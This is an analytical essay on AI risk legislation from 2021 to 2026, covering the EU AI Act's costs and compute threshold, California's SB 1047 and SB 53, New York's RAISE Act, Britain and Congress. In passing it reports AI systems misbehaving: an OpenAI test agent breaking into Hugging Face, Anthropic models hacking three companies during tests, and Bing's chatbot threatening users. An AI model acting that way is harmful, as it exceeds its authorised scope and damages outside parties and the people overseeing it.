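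By late 2026 his claim needs to be narrower. Economists can now calculate what a given risk would justify, and they can say roughly what would have to be true for AI to accelerate its own development. The gap is between the two. Jones has to assume the risk of extinction, while Cunningham and colleagues use measurements but stop before anything goes wrong. Sienicki and Sienicki do write about catastrophe in symbols, defining a gap between what AI can do and what people can control:

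G(t) = capability of AI − capacity to control it

But they concede that neither quantity has an agreed measure. They do not estimate the probability of extinction, and note that even a widening gap would not prove control inadequate.

Cowen's inference that somebody would have modelled a large danger by now has held up less well than his observation. Capable people have now tried, but a lack of data about systems that do not exist yet stopped them. They would lack that data whether the true risk was 30 per cent or one in a million.

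Data on smaller failures is starting to appear, such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. With enough incidents, researchers could try to estimate the frequency of large events from the frequency of small ones, as astronomers did for asteroid impacts. The method works for asteroids because a small impact does not change the path of the next one. But people react to AI incidents by tightening controls or by getting used to them, so researchers who extrapolate from small incidents could overestimate or underestimate the frequency of large ones.

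## AI laws in Europe and the American states, 2021–2026

Since 2021 the European Union, California and New York have passed laws that deal at least partly with catastrophes caused by AI. None of these laws is based on an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. Officials did make some calculations, but mostly about the cost of compliance.

### What the AI Act would cost

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. It mainly addressed software that marks exams, sorts job applicants or controls machinery, because such systems can injure people or treat them unfairly in ways that are hard to trace. Companies selling "high-risk" systems would have to meet requirements on data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. Human extinction hardly came up. A public consultation had drawn 1,215 contributions, and the Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) counts two written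 comments about "external threats to humanity".

The Commission's staff assumed that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop and that the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000, or 4 to 5 per cent. They took the highest forecast of European investment in AI in 2025 and guessed that 5 to 15 per cent of systems would count as high-risk:

€65 billion × 4–5% × 5–15% = roughly €100 million to €500 million

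Inspections by outside bodies would cost about another €100 million.

Three months later, a much larger figure made headlines. ITIF (2021), an American think tank on technology policy, predicted that the Act would be the world's most restrictive regulation of AI, and its Center for Data Innovation put the cost at more than €30 billion by 2025. The Center had taken its inputs from a study that the Commission had ordered, which estimated that compliance could add 17 per cent to the cost of a system. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), by the researchers behind that study, attributes the Center's figure to a probable mistake, which was to apply the 17 per cent to all spending on AI. The figures are consistent with this. The high forecast in the impact assessment adds up to €182 billion for 2021 to 2025, and 17 per cent of that is €31 billion. But the 17 per cent was meant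 only for high-risk systems whose makers did not already meet any of the requirements. If a tenth of systems are high-risk, as CEPS assumed, the cost falls to about €3 billion over five years, and to less after allowing for what careful companies do anyway.

The Commission's own figure looks too low, however. Seventeen per cent of €170,000 is about €29,000, more than four times what the Commission used. Part of the gap comes from the allowance for existing good practice. Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, point out that the Commission also omitted some categories of cost.

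The most expensive item in dispute was a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for checking a company's work. CEPS estimated that one would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up from scratch and €71,400 a year to maintain. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said that counting this cost would be misleading, because most companies making AI already had such a system. Voss (2022), a paper on the website of the German MEP Axel Voss, calculated that the expense would cut the profits of an average small or medium-sized firm by 40 per cent, assuming a turnover of €10 million. The impact assessment puts the average value added of small and medium-sized firms at only €174,000 a year, too little to pay for the system at all. The effect on these firms therefore depended mostly on how many already had one.

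The total cost depended on how many systems the law would classify as high-risk, which legislators had not yet decided, so better research could not have settled it. An evidence paper for the UK government noted that the study behind the impact assessment had calculated only the costs of compliance. The Commission described the benefits for safety and fundamental rights in words rather than numbers.

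Review by the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the Commission's impact assessments, made the analysis clearer. The Board told the staff to be more open about fixed costs, and later to explain where they had departed from the commissioned study. Its *Opinion* on the second draft was positive. The review could not show whether the Act was worth having. In a 2026 text on amending the Act, the Council of the EU admitted that the burden was "heavier than expected" because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The impact assessment had assumed that those standards would keep costs down. The amendments postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

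### The rules nobody assessed

The European Commission's proposal regulated AI by its use, but a model like the one behind ChatGPT is not built for one particular purpose. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nineteen months after the proposal. The national governments agreed on their position that December, and the European Parliament adopted its amendments in June 2023, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023). The governments and Parliament both added rules for general-purpose AI, and negotiators settled the final version in December 2023.

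Every provider of a general-purpose model must now document it, respect copyright and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains that systemic risks include making chemical or biological weapons easier to develop and losing control of autonomous models. The rules on systemic risk are the part of the Act closest to the argument about existential risk.

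The EU's rules on the most powerful AI models have the least analysis behind them of any part of the law. In a 2016 agreement, the Parliament and the Council promised to assess the impact of their substantial amendments when they considered it "appropriate and necessary". Neither published an assessment of these rules, so the EU had no estimate of their cost, though it had one for exam-marking software.

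In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, read the Parliament a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of AI scientists and executives, that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. But ChatGPT's popularity would probably have forced legislators to act even without such warnings, since an AI law that ignored the best-known AI product would have looked absurd. Opponents also relied on informal arguments. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for the models behind products like ChatGPT with codes of conduct, arguing that Europe's own AI companies needed room to grow.

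### Why 10²⁵

The legislators needed a way to tell which models carried systemic risk. They chose a compute threshold, a legal trigger set by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common rule of thumb shows how large that is:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

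Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would slightly exceed the threshold.

The Commission says the 10²⁵ threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models of the time, and nobody derived it from a study of how models of that size can harm people. According to Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act*, officials at a press conference also said the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models. They did not discuss which existing models were above it, and said that companies were "best placed to make this assessment".

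According to Recital 111 in the preamble to the EU AI Act, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and its systemic risk. Specialists who favoured compute thresholds claimed much less for them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "a very imperfect proxy", because it only roughly indicates what a model can do, which in turn only roughly indicates the danger. The paper still supports using compute, for practical reasons. Compute is easy to measure, so regulators can use it to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Companies also plan their training long in advance, so they can tell a regulator that a model will cross the threshold before they train it. These are good reasons to have some threshold, but they don't favour 10²⁵ operations over a number ten times larger or smaller.

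*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) found only one model on the European market, Inflection-2, that had officially passed the EU's training-compute threshold by July 2024, though GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and a few others probably had too. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated that few companies had spent $100 million on training one model but many had spent $10 million, and predicted that the EU would end up regulating far more companies than it intended.

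He was right. A Commission spokesman told Pinsent Masons, a law firm that runs a news service, that "large numbers of models" were probably above the threshold. He added that the Chinese company DeepSeek had reached the frontier with less compute, so the threshold could also miss models it was meant to cover. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, raised the same problem. Growth in compute alone is enough to make a fixed threshold obsolete. If the compute used by the largest models quadruples each year, a threshold set at the frontier will be one sixty-fourth of the frontier level after three years.

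The legislators had foreseen this and let the Commission change the threshold, or designate individual models, without a new law. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026), Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were about to exceed the threshold and that experts and EU governments wanted it updated, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so.

### SB 1047 and the veto

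California's legislature passed a stricter bill in August 2024. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train, and some costly modifications of them. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Supporters, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, argued from expert judgement that models might soon help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid.

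The legislature had estimates of what the bill would cost state agencies, but no estimate of how likely such a disaster was or how far the bill would reduce the risk. The bill's opponents had no better figures. According to the law firm Linklaters, OpenAI argued that the bill would "stifle innovation and push talent out of California". Anthropic used the language of cost-benefit analysis, writing that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but it gave no numbers for either.

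Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that there was a problem to solve and that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he would not accept a law that was not informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it set strict standards for even basic uses of a large model.

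"Empirical trajectory analysis" is not an established method, and Newsom did not say what result would have satisfied him. His specific criticisms did not depend on such an analysis, since one can see by reasoning alone that a small specialised model might be dangerous. He also offered no evidence for his prediction that the bill might curtail innovation. In a reply published by the California State Senate, Wiener called it "patently absurd" to imply that the bill had no basis in evidence, and complained that Newsom could have raised his objections while there was still time to amend it. Both men could claim that the evidence supported them, because there was plenty of evidence of how quickly models were improving but very little that they had caused anything like the harms in the bill.

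Newsom announced the same day that he would have the analysis done. He enlisted Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, and other researchers to study frontier models and their risks, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that Li had publicly criticised the bill.

### The working group's report

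Li led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, and Jennifer Chayes, a computer scientist at Berkeley. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. It reviews recent evidence on what models can do but does not estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Much of its argument comes from history.

Tobacco is the most important case. Cigarette companies had research showing that their products were harmful but publicly denied the harm for decades, so legislators and smokers made decisions without that information. The group gave a similar account of oil companies, whose scientists had predicted global warming. It learned from the early internet that designs chosen at the start are hard to change later. It concluded that governments should protect employees who report dangers, collect incident reports, make room for outside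 testing and require AI companies to disclose more.

The group also defined "evidence" more broadly than Newsom's message suggested, to include modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and historical comparison as well as harms that have already happened. It observed that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. People can predict this because physicists have a theory of the explosion, but there is no such theory for the loss of control over AI.

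Tobacco and oil, like most famous cases, are skewed examples because everyone already knows the danger was real. A group that had also studied the failed predictions about superpredators or Iraq's weapons might have been warier of acting on predictions. Still, the analogy supports disclosure rules fairly well, which is how the group used it. AI companies test their models privately and see failures that outsiders don't, much as tobacco companies had their own laboratories. A disclosure rule is useful if the hidden results are alarming and does little harm otherwise. The analogy would be a weak argument for banning a model, because nothing suggests that AI companies have proof of a coming catastrophe.

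Governor Newsom asked for an empirical analysis, but the respected experts who responded relied largely on analogies. The analogies were persuasive enough that Wiener rewrote his next bill, SB 53, to follow the experts' recommendations, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

### What SB 53 kept

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for companies with over $500 million in revenue |
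| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish | Write, follow and publish |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No such ban |
| Full shutdown | Required | Dropped |
| Outside audits | Yearly | Dropped |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Largest penalties | 10% of the cost of training compute, more for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

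SB 53 kept SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and most of its documentation and reporting duties, but dropped nearly every provision that would have let the state stop a company from doing what it wanted. Newsom had criticized SB 1047 for covering only the largest and most expensive models, yet a year later he signed SB 53, which does the same and exempts smaller companies from most of its requirements. The threshold was no better a measure of risk in 2025 than in 2024, but any mistakes matter less under SB 53 because they result in unnecessary reports rather than blocked products.

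Neither bill uses extinction as its test. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A court can apply that definition, and a legislator who thinks extinction is a fantasy can still vote for the bill.

### New York, Illinois and outside checks

New York made the same change without a governor's demand for analysis or an expert group. The RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after the legislature agreed to changes that brought it close to SB 53. The changes removed the ban on release and cut the maximum penalties from tens of millions of dollars to a few million. Companies must still publish safety plans and report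 incidents within 72 hours, and a new state office will oversee them from 2027. Illinois has also taken up the subject in SB 315.

The resemblance between the two states' laws suggests that evidence was not the main reason California dropped its strictest provisions. AI companies opposed the same provisions in both states and accepted disclosure in both. A governor who wanted a law without a fight with the industry would have ended up with something like SB 53 even without the report, though the report gave California a respectable reason for it.

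Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislative offices for *How New Issues Become Polarized* and studied AI laws that passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois between 2019 and 2022. Both parties often supported such laws at first, partly because neither had a fixed position on AI and both deferred to academics who seemed neutral. Sponsors also steered their bills towards policy areas where the parties were not already fighting. Agreement became harder as lobbyists organised and legislators moved from mild measures to stronger ones. Only about 2 per cent of the invited offices took the survey, and the case studies include only bills that passed, so the research cannot show how often deference to experts failed.

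SB 53 left companies' safety claims largely unchecked by outsiders, and two other California bills aim to produce better evidence for judging them. SB 813, as first drafted in 2025, would have let the state license private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models some protection against lawsuits. AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors and set rules for their conduct. But a certifier that AI companies choose and pay has a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis.

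### Evidence first, or rules that produce it

Academics have had a version of the argument between Newsom and Wiener. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, published in 2024 by the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani and sixteen others, argued that if policymakers want measures that commit them heavily, the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard". It proposed that researchers first classify the risks and then measure the marginal risk of AI, meaning how much it adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. Researchers should then list the possible policies and set out in advance which findings should lead a legislature to adopt which policies.

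*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that demanding evidence before acting can prevent anyone from getting it. Companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to release. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers routinely advise companies not to write dangers down, because a written warning can lose them a lawsuit. Without a duty to document risks, the companies that know most about them have a reason to record little, and legislators may take the lack of records as a sign of safety.

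Casper and colleagues also show that the demand for evidence is old. They print three unattributed quotations and invite readers to guess the sources. One is from a doctor telling Congress in 1965 not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", another is from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the third is from a letter that Representative Zoe Lofgren and colleagues wrote against SB 1047. The three sound alike, but people also ask for evidence when a danger is imaginary, so the resemblance doesn't show whether Lofgren was wrong. More seriously, Casper and colleagues complain that five of the seventeen people who signed the 2024 article had ties to companies that AI rules might affect, and that the article did not disclose those ties. A later note on the article said only that several signers had unlisted affiliations.

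Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules at once. They list fifteen process rules, such as registering models, assessing risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and partly adopted five, while the United States and Britain had each fully adopted one, a government institute for testing AI.

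By this distinction, SB 53 is almost entirely a process law, and by 2025 the two camps held fairly similar views. A shorter version of the Bommasani paper appeared in *Science* that summer as *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*. Its twenty authors included all three leaders of California's working group, and it argued that policy should speed up the production of evidence as well as follow it. There is still disagreement over who decides when the evidence is good enough for stronger laws. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that the field's best-known conference lead the effort to find out what scientists agree on. But Casper and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the twenty organisations with the most papers at that conference in 2023.

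The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs for some thirty governments, calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, while one that waits for strong evidence may be too late. A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let p be the chance that the danger is real, q the chance that a real danger strikes before good evidence of it arrives, L the loss, and C the cost of a law that would prevent it. Acting now costs C. Waiting has an expected cost of:

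p × q × L + p × (1 − q) × C

Suppose an AI danger has a 10 per cent chance of being real and would cause $100 billion in losses, and a law to prevent it would cost $1 billion. If the danger is real, the harm might come before the evidence does. If the chance of that is 20 per cent, waiting for evidence costs about $2.1 billion on average, so the government should act now. If it is 2 per cent, waiting costs about $0.3 billion, and the government should wait. The break-even point is about 9 per cent. People who agree on the size of a risk can therefore disagree about acting on it, because they expect different amounts of warning. Process rules are attractive on this account because they cost little and make it more likely that evidence will come before the harm. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the law works and that the evidence, when it comes, convinces people.

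### A privacy rule with a price

Casper and colleagues call the downside of a process rule such as registration "practically negligible", since the worst result is unnecessary paperwork for some companies. That is probably true of a law covering a dozen of the richest companies in the world, but California's privacy agency found that it is not true of process rules in general.

In 2024 the agency drafted rules for businesses that use software to make important decisions about people, such as those on loans, jobs or housing. The rules required risk assessments, security audits, notices to the people affected and, in many cases, a chance to opt out. California agencies, unlike the legislature, must prepare an economic assessment of any regulation expected to have an impact of more than $50 million a year. The assessment of these rules estimated that the package would cost about $3.5 billion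 in its first year and affect more than 50,000 businesses. It also predicted large benefits, but these came mainly from preventing cybercrime, so the rules on automated decisions had almost no estimated monetary benefit to weigh against their cost.

Business groups and legislators often quoted the figure. In 2025 the agency removed advertising based on people's behaviour from the rules, dropped most references to artificial intelligence, and limited the rest to software that replaces or substantially replaces a human decision. The estimated first-year cost fell to about $1.2 billion. The agency's board adopted the rules that July.

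Here formal analysis did change an AI policy, and quickly, though it was not the only pressure on the agency. Newsom had written to the agency urging restraint, and the technology industry would have fought the draft with or without an official estimate. But with the estimate, opponents could cite the agency's own number, which the agency could not dismiss. The board could also show that it had listened, because each deletion lowered the total. If the agency had been able to put a value on a fair loan decision, the board might have deleted less.

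SB 53 never faced a test of this kind because it was a statute, so its opponents had no official number to quote.

### Britain's institute and its missing bill

In 2023 Britain took the warnings about extinction more seriously than most governments did, but it has passed no law on frontier AI. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, invited governments and AI companies to a summit at Bletchley Park that November. In a joint declaration, 28 countries and the EU recognised that the most capable models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Sunak also set up the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, to test models. He argued against rushing to legislate, saying that a government cannot write sensible laws about something it does not yet understand.

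In its 2024 manifesto, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful AI models. After winning the election, it repeatedly delayed the bill, and newspapers reported that ministers wanted to stay aligned with the Trump administration. The campaign group ControlAI then tried to build pressure within Parliament. By its own account, it briefed more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025, and few of them had followed the subject closely. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed its statement, which describes superintelligent AI as a threat to national and global security and calls for binding regulation.

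Experts gave these warnings in person, without a formal model, and evidently convinced many of the people who heard them. But a backbencher risks very little by signing a statement, and the British government controls most of Parliament's time. By the autumn of 2026 the government had still not introduced a frontier AI bill. The institute, which needed only a decision by ministers and some money, had been running for almost three years. It can publish its findings about an AI model, but no statute requires a company to submit one for testing.

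## Washington and AI risk: testimony, incidents and elections, 2023–2026

California and New York had no federal law to follow when they wrote their AI laws. Between May 2023 and early December 2026, members of Congress heard many warnings of an AI catastrophe and introduced bills meant to prevent one, but Congress enacted none of them. Presidents could act without Congress, but their successors could revoke those actions in a day.

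### The printing press or the atomic bomb

On 16 May 2023, a Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, six months after the company released ChatGPT. He said that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", and asked for a federal agency to license the most capable models. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who often criticises the industry, wanted a safety review like the one for new drugs. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI. The witnesses argued from experience and comparison, and offered no model of the danger or of the cost of licensing.

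Senator Josh Hawley asked whether AI would turn out like the printing press or like the atomic bomb. Altman cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, as a precedent for an international regulator. At another hearing in July, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compared future AI models to cars and aeroplanes, which are useful but can kill people if engineers design them badly. He said models, too, should have to pass tests before release.

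Neustadt and May's exercise of listing likenesses and differences helps in judging the nuclear and aviation analogies. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium, but a trained model is a file, and anyone who obtains it can copy it. The chips used for training are more like uranium because they are expensive and few companies can make them, so the nuclear analogy supports tracking chips better than inspecting models. The aviation analogy supports testing, but engineers have investigated crashes for a century and know which tests predict them, while nobody in 2023 knew which tests would predict an AI catastrophe.

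Amodei also made a checkable prediction that AI might, within two or three years, let many more people carry out biological attacks. In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. This falls short of what he predicted, but it is more support than most warnings of catastrophe receive.

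The statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war came out on 30 May 2023, two weeks after Altman testified. The statement and the hearings put the subject on the agenda, but little legislation followed. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held closed forums that autumn. He said that all the executives and campaigners at the first one raised a hand when he asked whether government should help regulate AI. In May 2024, he and three colleagues published a plan that called for $32 billion a year for research and innovation and left safety rules to the committees.

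### Biden's order and the film

On 30 October 2023 Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, so he did not need a vote in Congress.

Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched the latest *Mission: Impossible* film, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, at Camp David. Reed said that if Biden had not been worried about AI before, he saw "plenty more to worry about" in the film. The film almost certainly did not start the White House's work on AI. Biden had met the heads of AI companies in May 2023, the film opened on 12 July, and on 21 July the White House announced that it was already developing an executive order. As with Reagan and *WarGames*,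 the film may have made a president more interested in a document his staff were already writing. Reed did not claim that it did more than that.

The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and Donald Trump repealed it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring regular reports from AI companies but had not finished it. The repeal reflected the parties' disagreement about regulation rather than new evidence about the danger, and neither party had an estimate of what the order would prevent or cost.

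### What the 99–1 vote meant

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

Senators were less united than the margin suggests. Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, also voted to remove it after his compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee failed. Blackburn was mostly concerned with protecting children online and preserving a Tennessee law that protects musicians from AI imitations. Many Republican governors did not want to lose their powers. Some opponents feared catastrophe, but the vote would probably have gone the same way without them. Trump has kept trying to restrain the states, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge their AI laws in court.

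Congress did enact a law on one harm from AI that spring. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. The House passed it 409 to 2. Cruz had sponsored it after hearing from a Texas teenager whose classmate had made fake nude pictures of her. Her story had a victim and a culprit, and the remedy was obvious, which is not true of a warning about extinction.

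### What was under way before the disclosures of July 2026

In September 2025, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had led the 2023 hearings, introduced a bill to have the Energy Department test advanced AI. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), the department would evaluate the risk of adverse incidents, including loss of control.

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill covering topics from teacher training to safety rules for the largest models. The same month, Trump signed an executive order under which officials began negotiating with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models. His administration had also placed export controls on two Anthropic models, which it lifted around the end of June.

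*July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes three disclosures from that month. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that someone had broken into its systems. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the intruder was an AI agent it had been testing with some safeguards deliberately switched off. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during security tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet.

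Several bills appeared within days. Senator Mark Warner introduced one on testing models before release on 21 July, the day OpenAI accepted responsibility. On 23 July, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems, and Obernolte and Trahan introduced their safety rules as the FRONTIER Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven other bills, containing most of the rest of Obernolte and Trahan's draft, cleared the House Science Committee in July. None had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called it "a frustratingly slow process".

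### A hoax and an accord

In early September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, including Jacob Coxon, publicly warned that their companies' products might threaten human existence. On 12 September Amodei published an essay asking the industry to slow down, and Altman and other leaders agreed with him.

Trump responded on 14 September by calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that he asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He meant this as a reason for suspicion, but such a call could also make the warnings more credible if the regulation would hurt the companies asking for it and not mainly their smaller competitors.

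House Speaker Mike Johnson gave a different reason, saying that companies could slow down if they wanted to, but that the country would lose its lead over China under a government moratorium. Thom Tillis, the only senator who had voted to keep the moratorium on state laws, rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to start by regulating itself. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports that some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until the House had passed safeguards. Johnson had already signalled that the House would not act before the elections.

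Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their bill, writing in a letter that the recent incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage AI agents could do (quoted in Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The incidents may have removed some colleagues' doubts, but the two senators had been convinced enough to write the bill ten months earlier. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, according to Lau and colleagues' *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

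Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) would go much further. It would permanently ban AI that exceeds human thinking across the board or could destroy humanity, and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a further ban on systems with warning signs, such as the ability to deceive humans or help design biological weapons. Those signs are easier to test for than superintelligence, but a broad reading of "deceive humans" might cover models already on sale. Sanders argued that if AI companies' leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them build more advanced products. He also compared the possible harm to Chernobyl and a pandemic. He and Casar announced the plan on 3 September,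 shortly before the employees spoke out, and released the text on 23 September.

On 29 September, two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chip company Nvidia. They agreed that internal and external auditors would assess safety. The accord is voluntary, and Congress had no part in it.

The warnings may explain why Trump held a public ceremony in September, but they don't fully explain the agreement. Officials were already in advanced talks with the companies about voluntary standards by 1 July, before any of the disclosures, and had sent the companies a draft by 27 July. An agreement also suited both sides because it let Trump respond to public alarm without a law that might restrain the industry.

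Trump then set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the end of January 2027, according to Lau and colleagues' *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on the incidents. Unlike the accord, the subpoenas are binding, and the commission did not need a new law to issue them.

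### Whether public discussion leads Congress

Coxon's warning spread on social media before most members of Congress commented on it. Daniel Schiff, who also helped run the email experiment with state legislative offices, has studied whether members of Congress usually follow the public in this way. For *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024), he collected 4.9 million public Twitter messages about AI from 2017 to 2019, along with 1,477 by members of Congress and 5,773 New York Times articles. He used keywords to identify those that discussed innovation, ethics or international competition, and compared the weekly totals.

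| Rise in public messages about | Extra messages from Congress that week | Increase over the average | Chance of a result this large if there were no link |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.3% |
| Innovation | 0.46 | 20.2% | 1.5% |
| Ethics | 0.26 | 13.1% | 14.9% |
| Competition | 0.03 | 3.7% | 73.3% |

Each row shows what accompanied a rise of one standard deviation in public messages. When Schiff reversed the comparison, a similar rise in messages from Congress accompanied an increase of only 2.4 per cent in messages from the public, which suggests that the public leads Congress. Another model, which compared each week with the two before it, supported the same conclusion.

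Schiff concludes that the public seems to influence Congress only on AI in general and its economic side. The figures don't establish that the influence is limited to these topics because, by a rough calculation from the table, the estimates for ethics and innovation are too imprecise to tell apart. Over the period, the share of Congress's messages about AI that discussed ethics rose from almost none to about half, while the public's interest in ethics barely grew, so something other than the public probably caused most of that rise.

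Schiff warns that the results don't prove cause and effect, because a news event could make the public and Congress talk about AI in the same week. People who use AI hashtags are also not typical voters. He measured messages rather than bills or votes, and he did not study the fear of catastrophe separately, since few people were discussing it then. The study makes it plausible that the public alarm of September 2026 helped get members of Congress talking, but it can't show whether talk leads to a law.

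### The November elections

On 3 November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. They will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. In an NBC exit poll, 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor. According to other reports, the question was about AI and data centres together.

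Voters could call several issues major, so the total of 56 per cent does not show that AI was their main concern. It also does not show what they wanted done about AI, and many of these voters would have chosen the same party anyway. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that voters' main concerns were the economy, the price of petrol, corruption and the state of democracy.

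Voters in ten states also decided local measures on data centres. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 measures and says voters favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, a North Dakota town of fewer than a thousand people. Rosebud Consulting counted 44 approved measures. Many of the measures apply only above a certain size, typically 25 megawatts of electricity, or for a limited time, such as 180 days. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) therefore overstates the result when it says that voters everywhere except Harwood banned construction or halted all planned facilities.

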